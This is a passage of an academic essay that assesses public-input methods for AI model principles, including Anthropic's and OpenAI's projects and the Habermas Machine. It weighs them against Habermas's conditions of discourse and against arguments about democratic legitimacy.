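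In *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, 2024), members of the public use online dialogues to agree on objectives for a model's answers, and experts write detailed rules to achieve them. In a trial on mental health, researchers estimated that at least 96 per cent of the US public supported the objectives, with a margin of error of two points. This method comes closer to obtaining agreement to a final text, because the estimate is of support for the objectives themselves. It does not cover the experts' rules, which do more to determine what a model says to someone in distress. But it is reasonable to leave clinical details to clinicians if the public has approved the objectives.

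### Ranking answers without reading the rules

In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a similar study, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged sample answers. The company then compared their judgments with its Model Spec. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their own languages, but all had to be able to read English.

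OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and generated four answers to each, three of them written to reflect different realistic views of how best to respond. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written for judging the answers, and added their own.

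OpenAI then gave the same answers to the Model Spec Ranker, an AI model instructed to rank them according to the Spec. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

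The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI refers to participants' "pairwise preferences", which suggests that it counted how often a person and the ranker put two answers in the same order. With four answers, 80 per cent agreement means matching on about five of the six pairs, while random rankings would match on three on average, or 50 per cent. Judging the result also requires knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. If that figure were also about 80 per cent, the ranker would be doing about as well as another person.

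It is also uncertain how much of the agreement came from the Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already learned from data about human preferences, and that many passages in the Spec are open to interpretation. Because of that earlier training, the ranker might rank the answers much as people do even without the Spec. Running it again with no Spec, or with a different one, would show how much the document contributed. Even then, a person who prefers the answers that a rule favours has not necessarily accepted the rule. She might like them for other reasons and object to the rule once she read it.

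### From rankings to changes in the Spec

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, suggested changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The automated method missed that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher noticed this, but no researcher could read the responses of a million people.

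Both methods require guessing a general rule from particular choices. Suppose most participants prefer an answer that calls astrology baseless to one that describes it neutrally. They might want models to be blunt about all pseudoscience, or only when the user asks for an opinion. They might just think the blunt answer was better written. Their explanations would help narrow this down, but OpenAI concedes that the only sure way to know is to go back and ask people about the proposed change and its effects.

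OpenAI staff reviewed the proposed changes to the Model Spec internally, weighing them against safety policy, changes already under way and risks that individual rankings could not reveal. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI was less willing to change the parts of the Model Spec that users and developers cannot override.

Some of this filtering is defensible. A person who ranks four answers to a request for a campaign message is thinking about one message, while OpenAI has to consider what would happen if someone used its models to send millions, each tailored to its recipient. Participants also judged erotica without having to weigh it against the safety of children. Only OpenAI's staff considered both the preferences and the risks, but OpenAI could have explained the risks to participants and asked them again. Some might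 have changed their minds, and OpenAI would have learned whether the others still disagreed after hearing its reasons.

Anthropic's participants voted on sentences that closely resembled the final principles but saw little of how those sentences would affect a model. OpenAI's participants saw concrete answers, so they had a better idea of the behaviour they were judging, but they never saw the rules that staff derived from their choices. OpenAI lists this as a limitation. It also worries that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts harder to interpret.

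### Public input by late 2026

Public input has had some influence on the principles of commercial models, but company staff still write and approve them. Participants in the 2023 vote read in the instructions that Anthropic would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". Anthropic did so for the experimental Public model, but Claude continued to rely on the constitution that employees had put together. In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the public's list, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

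In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have and explains why. Its staff wrote the document with comments from outside experts and did not put it to a public vote. The results of a Polis vote would be harder to use in a text like this than in a list, because the text needs reasons and participants in 2023 supplied only rules and votes. OpenAI's method would suit it better in this respect, since participants explained their rankings.

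OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists public feedback as a regular source of changes to the Model Spec, along with problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products. Anyone who works at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI attributes many changes since 2024 to public feedback, and names collective alignment as one of the methods it is investing in.

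According to the same account, OpenAI's staff found that they could often reach real consensus, especially when they wrote down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. They want the Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". A principle favouring the response with the most good qualities would not meet this standard. The members of the public who approved that principle in 2023 could propose a more exact rule, but they could not ask one another what the principle meant.

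On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as a response to more capable models, which need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users can direct the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI also admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Public approval of the Spec would therefore not guarantee that the models follow it.

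In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the technology writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He considers it still a set of rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. He thinks few people would disagree with the five values, but they often conflict, so the Spec is necessarily about trade-offs. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

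A public vote on the five values would therefore probably be nearly unanimous, and OpenAI would learn very little from it. It would learn more from a vote on cases where the values conflict, such as whether a model should carry out a legal request that the user is likely to regret. Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking members of the public where they disagree with how it has balanced the values. That is a better question than whether they like the values, and people can now read the full text before answering, which the participants in 2023 and 2025 could not do. But their answers are comments on a text already in force, and OpenAI's staff will decide which comments to act on.

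## The procedures measured against the conditions of discourse

Company staff made the final decisions about the principles in both public-input projects, and a model decides which drafts the members of a Habermas Machine group see. The four conditions of discourse (inclusion, equal voice, sincerity, and no force except that of reasons) help us judge how much this matters. Since no real discussion fully meets them, a shortfall counts against a procedure mainly when it is large, or when it comes from the procedure itself and more effort would not reduce it.

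The conditions also presuppose that people are arguing with one another. This is obvious at a village meeting but doubtful for the procedures here, so the exchange of reasons needs a separate assessment.

### Inclusion

Wider inclusion is central to Tessler and colleagues' 2026 defence of AI mediation. They quote Habermas's requirement that a discussion exclude "no one capable of making a relevant contribution", and ask what would change if organisers no longer had to choose whom to invite. The amount of text that the largest models can process at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

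Larger groups help because they are more likely to include someone with an unusual objection. Suppose one adult in a hundred knows of a problem with votes at 16 that nobody else would think of. A random group of five would have about a 5 per cent chance of including such a person, and a random assembly of 200 about 87 per cent. But the 2023 assembly worked in about 40 small groups, each with its own statements, so two people who knew of the problem could have raised it in two groups at most. The other groups would have reached agreement without hearing of it.

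Having a large number of participants does not help people whom the organisers never invite, such as sixteen-year-olds when the question is the voting age. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe lists moral inclusivity among the issues that an AI generator of consensus might raise, along with the nature of the agreement and its implicit rationality. He thinks AI can benefit deliberation and means his remarks to be constructive. Inclusivity is connected to the nature of the agreement, because if a text pleases the people present at the expense of those absent, stronger agreement among those present does not make it a better norm.

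The public-input projects face the same problem on a larger scale, because people all over the world use the models. Anthropic's participants were all American, and OpenAI's could all read English. Distrust of AI may narrow such samples further, as the German survey suggests.

### Equal voice

The Habermas Machine comes closest to meeting the second condition, at least within a group. Each member has the same time and space to write, nobody can talk over her, and all ballots count equally. In most meetings, by contrast, confident speakers take more than their share of the time.

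Taking part in writing still favours people who write well. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI coach could help members clarify their views beforehand, but they warn that one-to-one coaching builds rapport and so makes manipulation easier.

An equal voice also includes the right to introduce any assertion, and here the procedure does worse. Nicolás Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the designers and a language model set the agenda. The model generated questions from the designers' examples, one of which asked whether it would be good to "further increase" taxes on corporations. The word "further" can imply that these taxes have already risen considerably. The designers then removed questions they thought might provoke extremist or offensive answers. Palomo Hernández contrasts this with the political scientist Robert Dahl's criterion that the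 members of a democratic association should control its agenda. He also invokes reflexivity, the requirement that people be able to contest anything, including the procedure they are using.

He grants that writing the questions is not strictly part of the machine, and that a group could bring its own. Doing so would answer most of the objection. But a member who found the question misleading could only say so in her opinion or critique, because no step lets the group change the question.

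Polis did better at letting participants set the agenda, since anyone in Anthropic's project could propose a rule, while OpenAI's participants did not choose the prompts. In both projects, people had roughly equal chances to respond but no say over the final wording.

### Sincerity

The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they think, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. Privacy gives members less reason to pretend, because no neighbour or employer will learn what they wrote. But participants in the experiments had nothing at stake, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would bluff in a dispute that mattered to them.

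A member who would accept a trial in local elections might write that she will settle for nothing less than votes at 16 in every election. The ranking method limits what she can gain by exaggerating when the system counts predicted ballots. But the drafting model processes her paragraph before that count, and it may produce bolder drafts to fit her stated position. Tessler and colleagues add that people who use the system repeatedly may learn to manipulate it even if they don't understand how it works.

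Privacy also makes insincerity harder to detect. The philosopher Paolo Monti (2026) explains in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that, in Habermas's theory, a speaker vindicates her claim to be sincere by acting consistently with what she says about herself. Villagers who have known one another for years can compare a speaker's words with her actions, but members of a Habermas Machine group see neither what the others write nor how they behave.

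Voters on Polis could also have gained by voting insincerely. If 88 per cent of each opinion group agreed with a rule and voted honestly, it would score 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.77, and pass the cut-off of 0.723. If some of those supporters, making up 4 per cent of each group, voted against it only to help rival rules, it would score 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.71, and fail. There is no sign that anyone did this, and participants did not know what the cut-off would be. A company that repeated the exercise with published selection rules would have to take the possibility seriously.

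### No force but that of reasons

The fourth condition requires that nothing other than reasons push people towards an answer, and that reasons actually move them. Private mediation does well on the first requirement. Tessler and colleagues point out that members need not worry about looking bad to the others or to the mediator. A tenant can contradict her landlord in private mediation even if she would never do so at a public meeting. Participants reported that they almost never felt unwanted pressure, which supports this defence.

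The second part is much less certain. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on scaling up deliberation with AI, describes the machine's purpose as assessing argument quality and identifying fallacies, but no part of the system does either.

The opinion-exposure experiment gives a further reason for doubt. Participants read paragraphs that typically included reasons as well as positions, yet only groups that read a statement made from such paragraphs moved closer together. If the members' reasons were enough to produce this convergence, reading the original paragraphs should have produced some of it. The statement may have arranged the reasons better or included a compromise that nobody had considered, and that would count as a reason. But its wording may also have influenced members, or it may have shown them which position the group was moving toward.

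Palomo Hernández argues that the shift cannot come from argument between peers, because there was none, and attributes it to the machine's "imposition" of a potential agreement. "Imposition" is too strong a word for a text that members could criticise and rank last, but he is right that the convergence alone is not evidence that people reasoned with one another.

The public-input projects put little social pressure on participants, but also gave them few reasons to consider. A Polis participant could approve a rule without reading an argument for or against it. OpenAI's participants gave the company reasons for their rankings, but other participants had no chance to answer them.

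### Whether the critique round is an exchange of reasons

Palomo Hernández says participants in a Habermas Machine session act only four times, writing twice and evaluating the machine's texts twice. His count leaves out their final choice between two winners. He compares this to the division of labour in a factory, where managers break a complex job into simple tasks. In his view, people supply and rate opinions while the machine does the work that used to require skill in argument. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and calls the participant a "political patient" instead of a political agent. Bernard Reber, in *AI and Deliberation*, similarly thinks such tools resemble "sophisticated surveys" more than genuine deliberation.

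The critique round is the best counterexample because, unlike answers to an ordinary survey, the members' criticisms improved the text by the members' own standards.

Suppose a member objects that a trial in local elections would force councils to keep two lists of voters. The drafter might then add to the statement that any trial "should be affordable". A supporter who reads this doesn't learn what the objection was. She might have replied that Scottish councils already register sixteen-year-olds for local elections, but she doesn't know there is anything to reply to, and the session ends after the second vote. The objection affected the text, but nobody answered it. The critique round therefore lets members give reasons to the drafter, but not respond to each other's reasons.

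In academic peer review, people exchange reasons in writing without all knowing who the others are. Referees write anonymously to an editor and may never meet the author, but the author reads their reports and answers them point by point, and the referees can judge her answers. The Habermas Machine does not give its participants access to one another's objections or an opportunity to reply.

Polis and OpenAI's rankings fall further short of discourse than the Habermas Machine does, because no participant's criticism led to a revised text that the participants then saw. Tessler and colleagues argue that platforms such as Polis, which are built on separate statements and votes, may miss the reasoning behind people's views, which matters for finding agreement.

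### What people lose by not meeting

In the BLOG@CACM post *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the ethics of technology, imagines people in isolated pods who make policy by interacting only with the Habermas Machine. He thinks it is wrong to call this deliberation. Tessler and colleagues present avoiding friction between people as an advantage, whereas Sætra thinks disagreements and emotional responses help people understand the values behind one another's positions. He also doubts that support for a machine's text can replace the mutual respect people develop by dealing with one another. He accepts that technology might optimise the search for consensus, but he considers that a different activity from deliberation.

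Habermas's conditions don't mention trust or empathy, so someone could accept all of Sætra's observations and still think the machine meets the conditions. But friction matters to discourse ethics because, as Habermas puts it, the terms in which a person describes her own interests "must be open to criticism by others". In a Habermas Machine group, no neighbour could have questioned the farmer's belief that she needed water at dawn. The system would have taken her demand as given and looked for a text that accommodated it.

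Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to make it easier to find information, understand technical arguments and express a view, but not to shorten the slow work of coming to terms with other people's perspectives. By this sensible standard, a tool that translated the farmer's remarks for a neighbour would be welcome, but one that settled their disagreement before they had spoken would not.

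A broader objection concerns politics outside the group. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández argued in 2025 that technological fixes for deliberation reinforce depoliticisation and disintermediation. Depoliticisation means treating a political conflict as a technical problem, so that an optimised text replaces political action. Disintermediation means that people participate as isolated individuals, without the parties, unions and associations that normally connect them to public life. In his own paper, Palomo Hernández adds that these organisations carry arguments between small forums and the wider public, and that the machine leaves them out.

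A low-paid worker who writes alone for five minutes about the minimum wage may not know the best case for her own side, which a union could have given her. The objection therefore concerns equal voice as well as politics in general. But it also applies to most citizens' assemblies, since they select individuals and exclude organisations. Palomo Hernández says that many of his criticisms extend to other organised forums, and argues that AI reproduces or worsens their limitations.

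### Agreement as a prediction, a presupposition and a goal

Tessler and colleagues named their system after Habermas because, as they put it in 2024, he proposed that if rational people deliberate under idealised conditions, "agreement will emerge in the public sphere". *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), a post on a blog about Habermas and Rawls, replies that the book they cite contains no such statement, and nor does any of his other works. It makes three points:

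- Habermas does not expect even an ideal discussion of a political issue to end in agreement. Conflicts of interest or value often require a compromise or a majority vote.
- In his theory, political agreements come from institutions such as parliaments. The public sphere outside them is a place of open and continuing dissent.
- What he says in the book is that people who enter a discourse must suppose that they could "in principle" reach agreement, "if only the argumentation could be conducted openly enough and continued long enough".

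Palomo Hernández draws a similar conclusion from a 2022 article in which Habermas calls consensus "unattainable". On this reading, participants must be open to agreement, since otherwise they would only be trying to impose their positions, but a discussion that ends in disagreement has not failed.

The dispute is partly about the difference between a presupposition and a prediction. Two historians arguing over who wrote an unsigned letter both presuppose that enough evidence and discussion would settle the matter, since otherwise they would have no reason to argue. Neither has to predict that they will agree, and they may never do so.

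The critics are right about politics, and the machine's questions were political, but their reading goes too far if they extend it to moral norms. Habermas holds that agreement under ideal conditions guarantees that a moral judgement is correct, so it is more than a precondition for talking. The 2024 article's sentence about idealised conditions is a fair approximation of that view. The mistake was to apply it to the public sphere and to questions such as the level of taxes.

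The mistake matters if it leads people to infer from agreement that a discussion was close to ideal. That inference would fail even if ideal discussion always produced agreement, because wording, fatigue or a shared error can produce agreement too.

Palomo Hernández also claims that the machine cannot end without an agreement. More precisely, it cannot end without producing a text, but that text may describe a disagreement, or nobody may agree with it. Still, no ballot includes the option "none of these", and adding it would let members record that they had found no common ground.

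### Whether a mediator that optimises for agreement acts strategically

A mediator that selects whatever wording will win the most endorsement seems to act strategically rather than communicatively, like the rich neighbour who hinted at a donation to get the road cleared.

For example, one draft might support a local trial with a true but dull reason, while another supports the same trial with a false claim that three of the five members will like. If the reward model predicts the members' preferences correctly, the Habermas Machine selects the second draft. Someone who wanted the members to understand the issue would reject that draft or point out the error. Because the procedure selects drafts by popularity and does not separately consider truth, it has the structure of strategic action.

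The strategy here belongs to the people who chose endorsement as the target. A strategic actor has aims of her own, so their choice doesn't show that the model is scheming. The same people also told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements. Habermas distinguishes open strategic action, such as bargaining, from manipulation, which works only if the other side doesn't notice it. People who would still endorse a text after learning how the system selected it have not been manipulated in this sense.

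Strategic selection also does not make the members' own endorsements strategic. People can find a good argument in an advertisement and accept it because it is good. But they lose a reason to trust the source, since the advertiser would have used a bad argument if it sold more.

Human caucus mediators are open to the same charge, and some of their techniques are worse. James Coben, a law professor who has worked as a mediator, describes how a mediator may have brought about a settlement. She may have put a box of tissues on the table and used empathy strategically on an injured worker, arranged an awkward silence, or copied a manager's way of speaking to put him at ease. In a private session, she may also have exaggerated how well the talks were going. The Habermas Machine sends every member the same texts, so it cannot give the two sides different accounts.

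The lay mediators in the 2024 experiment earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred, so they had the same target as the machine. If optimising for endorsement is strategic, they were acting strategically too.

A human mediator can do otherwise, however. *Habermas's theory of communicative action as a theoretical framework for mediation practice* (Chilton and Wyant Cuzzo, 2005) recommends Habermas's presuppositions of argument as a guide for mediators. A mediator who followed them could ask whether someone was missing from the talks. She could carry an objection from one room to the other and return with the reply, so that the parties exchanged reasons even if they never met. She could also refuse to recommend a popular settlement that rested on a misunderstanding. The charge therefore applies to any mediator, human or artificial, who treats agreement as the only measure of success.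 A human mediator can recognise this and change her own aim, but an AI mediator needs someone else to change its aim.

How much the charge matters depends on the purpose of the mediation. Two firms that want to end a dispute over late deliveries may be content with a contract that each signs for its own benefit, and a strategic mediator can serve them well. But a mediator that aims only at agreement is a poor guide for a group that wants to know whether a norm deserves acceptance. Even for settling disputes, people have disagreed about mediation since long before language models. *The Possibility of Personal Empowerment in Dispute Resolution* (2005) uses Habermas and Michel Foucault, a French theorist of power, to examine whether community mediation empowers the parties, as its advocates claim, or is a means of social control, as its critics say.

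### Language models as partners in discourse

Monti argues that language models cannot be partners in discourse. In Habermas's theory, a speaker implicitly claims that what she says is true, that it is appropriate under the norms she shares with others, and that she means it. Each claim depends on a relation to something beyond language: the natural world, a social world she shares with her listeners, and her own inner life. Monti holds that a language model has none of these relations, so it produces sentences that have the form of such claims but cannot vouch for them.

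Monti's second argument is that chatbots lack self-direction. People can be persuaded to change the norms they follow, whereas developers set a model's guidelines from outside. If they forbid certain words, he says, the chatbot cannot use those words, contest the ban or revise it. The example is too simple for current chatbots, which can object to a rule but still cannot change it by winning the argument. He calls such systems "linguistic machines", which perform communication without being communicative agents. He thinks better explanations of their outputs would make conversations with them closer to reasoned dialogue, but still not reciprocal.

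Paolo Capriati (2024), in *Ricercare l'intesa con una macchina*, takes the opposite view. In Habermas's theory, an interlocutor must aim at understanding and have a legitimate interest, and Capriati sees nothing in principle that stops a machine from meeting both conditions. One of his arguments starts from the problem of other minds. We cannot check directly whether other people understand us, so we judge by how they speak and act. If that is good enough for people, he argues, communication with machines poses no new kind of problem.

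Capriati's argument is a good reply to the claim that machines could never take part in discourse. It doesn't show that the models in the Habermas Machine took part, because they had no recognisable interest in the voting age and no way to answer for what they wrote. But the verdict on the machine doesn't depend on this dispute, because the machine drafts texts for people to judge and, like a ballot paper, doesn't need to be a partner in discourse.

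The dispute matters more for *Habermolt*, whose agents deliberate on their users' behalf. *Habermolt* argues that people's limited attention now restricts participation more than the mediator's capacity does. But the conditions of discourse regulate reading, answering and reconsidering, which the agents do for their users. Habermas also insists that each person give her own yes or no. On Monti's account, a deliberation among such agents has no participants until the users themselves read the result and respond.

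Monti's other concern does apply to the Habermas Machine. People work out what they want partly through the words available to them, so a system that supplies the words can influence what they conclude. When a neighbour offers a new description of someone's needs, that person can question it, and the neighbour may revise it. A model's vocabulary comes from its training and from choices by its developers, who are not in the conversation. If many groups relied on one model to express what "we believe", its developers could affect the terms of many discussions at once. Monti regards such influence as a possible form of domination.

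### The designers' defence

Tessler and colleagues start from what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma: organisers want broad participation, political equality and careful deliberation, but methods that achieve two of these tend to sacrifice the third. A general election is open to nearly everyone and counts votes equally, but voters need not deliberate. A deliberative poll offers equality and deliberation, but only to a few hundred people. A resident who isn't invited to an assembly gains little from the quality of its conversation. For most people, the realistic alternative to the machine is no discussion, so it would be unfair to compare the machine only with an ideal discussion.

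This argument is strong when groups are large. If 1,000 people each wrote 65 words, a participant reading 240 words a minute would need about four and a half hours to read everything, and she could reply to only a few of the others, so some form of summary is unavoidable. In a group of five, however, she could read the other four paragraphs in about a minute. Group size did not require the experiments to be private, so their privacy was a choice about pressure and candour.

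The designers also say the system should not produce binding policies, but proposals for people to criticise, revise, approve or reject. Experts could give evidence first, and a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before showing them to a group. Participants could also challenge one another's factual claims in a side discussion modelled on Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts.

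These plans answer Palomo Hernández's complaint that the machine treats its agreement as final, at least for its intended use. They are a weaker answer on the exchange of reasons, because that exchange would happen in other parts of the process. A citizens' assembly that used the machine to draft a text and then argued about it for two days might meet the conditions well, but mostly because of the arguing.

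Some of the designers' evidence has the same limitation. They cite a 2023 finding by Gelauff and colleagues that participants rated AI-facilitated discussions on Stanford University's deliberation platform about as highly as discussions with human moderators. People on that platform talk to one another by video, so the result supports using AI to chair a conversation but not to replace one. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may fail to build empathy, reciprocity and trust, and leave open whether people need these to produce a good proposal.

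### What better design could change

Most of the shortfalls are matters of degree that organisers could reduce:

| Condition | Habermas Machine | Public-input projects | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | British adults only | US adults in 2023; English readers from 19 countries in 2025 | Wider recruitment, and advocates for absent people |
| Equal voice | Strong within a group, on questions set in advance | Similar chances to respond, but staff settled the wording | Participants choose the questions and vote on the final text |
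| Sincerity | Assumed, with nothing at stake | Assumed | Trials in which the result matters |
| Only reasons move people | Little social pressure; cause of the convergence unclear | Little social pressure; few reasons on offer | Fact-checking, and the best case for and against each text |
| Exchange of reasons | One round of criticism, which reaches others only through a redraft | None between participants | Objections and replies that the whole group can read |

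*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* offers the most detailed plan for improvement, though nobody has tested it yet. Each clause of a statement would carry links to the contributions behind it. The system would check a link by rewriting the clause without that contribution and comparing the two versions. Participants could challenge clauses that they thought misrepresented them, up to three times in each round, and people from poorly represented groups would get more challenges. Every statement would include a line naming the remaining conflicts of value, and people would have to ratify the result and could veto it.

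With these links, the supporter of votes at 16 could trace "should be affordable" back to the objection about two lists of voters. If she could also reply to the objector, the group would be exchanging reasons. Pseudonyms would preserve much of the protection that privacy now gives members. Some pressure would return, because people who see that they are outnumbered may give way. Organisers could limit the damage by recording everyone's private opinion first, to give them independent judgements to compare with the later ones.

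Selecting drafts for their predicted popularity is harder to mend, because it is how the method works. The blueprint would widen the target by giving each draft the score

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity measures how well it reflects the minority clusters, and erasure is a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. The organisers and participants' representatives would agree on acceptable ranges for the four weights before the discussion began. The resulting statements would probably be fairer. But none of the four terms measures whether a claim is true or a reason is good, so a false claim that every cluster believed could score well on all of them.

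Designers could add a fact-checking term that would catch some errors, but not a reliable term for the soundness of moral reasons. People would first have to agree on which reasons were sound, and on Habermas's account they can find that out only by arguing. A system could instead select the drafts whose reasons differed most and leave the group to argue about them, but it would then no longer be searching for the text people were most likely to endorse, which is what its designers built it to find.

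## What public agreement can do for a model's principles

Suppose that 1,000 randomly chosen American adults consider a principle for a chatbot: "If a user describes violence at home, urge them to call the police." They hear from experts, discuss the wording with one another and vote on the final text, with 880 for and 120 against. A company then trains its model on the principle and offers the model worldwide.

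The company could claim that the vote makes the principle morally correct, is evidence that it is correct, or gives the company authority to apply it to users. Advocates of public input often don't say which they mean, and the arguments for each are quite different.

### Where moral theory leaves matters open

A company could ask ethics experts to choose its model's principles. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine reasons for asking the public instead. They separate the choice of principles from the engineering that builds them into a model. Constitutional AI is part of the engineering, because developers can use it with principles chosen by philosophers, employees or a public assembly.

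The case for asking the public starts from the fact that thoughtful people disagree about which considerations matter, how much weight each deserves, whether such questions have a single correct answer, and how anyone could find it. A company could answer any user who objected if it could prove its principle correct. No company can do this, so Steingrüber and Baum say there is a "justificatory gap". Advocates of democratic input hope to fill the gap with the political justification that the company may apply the principle because the people subject to it had a say.

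If this argument works, it supports a claim to authority. It cannot also show that the principle is correct, because its premise is that nobody can establish that.

Some advocates add that the public makes better decisions, for instance because people know their own interests better than experts do. Others rely on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 1,001 independent voters has a 55 per cent chance of judging correctly, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each has a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a panel of experts could use the theorem too. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer to find, which is hard to reconcile with the doubts that led people to want a vote.

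They see more promise in an argument about coercion. Someone can coerce a partner by controlling what she does with her bank account, and a company might similarly coerce people by controlling what their AI assistant will do. To show that democratic input is the remedy, its advocates would have to establish four claims:

- A company can coerce users through a model's principles.
- This coercion would be unjustified.
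- A democratic process could justify it.
- Experts could not deal with the problem without such a process.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all of them. An assistant that refuses to order meat does not coerce a user who can easily buy it herself or switch to another assistant, though it might if everyone had to shop through it. A company might also justify its choice by a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. For example, if its experts were 70 per cent confident in a theory that scores a principle at +2 and 30 per cent confident in one that scores it at −10, the weighted score would be 1.4 − 3, or −1.6. The company would reject the principle in favour of an alternative that scored zero, without holding a vote.

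A democratic process also needs rules of its own, which some people may reasonably reject. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. If people disagree deeply, they may agree only on principles too thin to govern a model, so someone would have to add more without their approval. Finally, experts could set the principles without coercing anyone if people always had several differently aligned models to choose from.

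The bootstrapping problem seems the least serious of these, because every democracy began with rules that nobody had voted on, and people can revise such rules later. The freedom to switch is a stronger but limited objection. A woman whose husband has just hit her is unlikely to compare chatbots, and rival companies may have trained theirs on much the same principle. Switching also doesn't help people affected by somebody else's chatbot. The need for authority therefore grows as people depend more on a model. Steingrüber and Baum themselves suggest combining expert judgement with public input, along with safeguards against a monopoly or a set of models that are too similar.

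### Majorities and the quality of norms

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think public preferences are the wrong target. They want developers to train AI to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to let it adapt to local values only within those limits. They value democratic legitimacy but argue that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, since majorities have endorsed discriminatory ones.

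Kazeev and Phan take their examples mostly from surveys. According to UNICEF, about 30 per cent of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Other surveys find that majorities in much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality. Kazeev and Phan also note that 68 per cent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but this is weaker evidence because a person can believe it and still object to the practice.

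Surveys record what people think before any discussion, so their results are a stronger objection to adding up preferences than to a process like the one in the example. But well-informed people can still reach a discriminatory conclusion after careful discussion, so Kazeev and Phan's distinction holds for good processes too.

An expert who has found the right principle does not gain a right to impose it on everyone. Kazeev and Phan's limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness cannot entirely replace public judgement either. They chose these limits because each can be tested independently of people's preferences, and they say that values such as gender roles cannot. By lawfulness they mean that rules are predictable and apply uniformly. A law that always gave daughters half a son's inheritance could pass that test. To condemn it, they would need a moral premise about equality, and they would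 have the same difficulty justifying that premise as everyone else.

Kazeev and Phan leave many questions open to local variation, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation. Their argument is therefore best understood as limiting what a public vote may decide.

### Abiri's public constitution

Legal scholar Abiri argues in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that a company cannot give its own constitution the authority of law. Publishing clear principles lets people see and debate the values behind a model. But the company does not speak for any political community, and it writes for "humanity" as a whole, which has no shared institutions for approving such a text. He compares Anthropic's constitution to Facebook's Oversight Board, which resembles a court but gets its authority from Facebook.

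In Abiri's alternative, each country would write its own AI constitution in four stages:

1. Schools, public bodies and others teach people about AI and what such a constitution does.
2. Members of the public contribute ideas and concerns through hearings and online consultations.
3. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives drafts the text, with some protection from public pressure so that its members can compromise.
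4. The public debates the draft and ratifies it, in a referendum or through an elected body.

The law would then require, or strongly encourage, developers to train every powerful model used in the country on the result. An AI court would hear complaints and publish its rulings. If it found that a lending system refused qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than similar white applicants, developers could use the case to train later models. The court could do less about models already in use, because retraining them is expensive. In the United States, judges might also treat the requirement as compelled speech, and Abiri leaves open whether it would be constitutional.

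The ratification stage is the most useful part of the proposal, and neither Anthropic's project nor OpenAI's included one. A vote of 1,000 people would be part of the consultation or drafting stage. The authority to bind everyone else in the country would come from institutions that already have it.

Abiri, however, uses "legitimacy" slightly differently, to mean a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. He says that what counts is whether citizens believe the principles make decisions fairer, even if they don't. People can form that belief too easily. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research in which the outward form of legality alone made policies, including censorship of online speech, seem more legitimate to people in China. He therefore asks for credible representation, public records, a duty to respond to what participants say, and an impartial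 review that can change outcomes. A process with these features would have a real claim to authority, even for someone who cares about more than public belief.

### Control over more than the text

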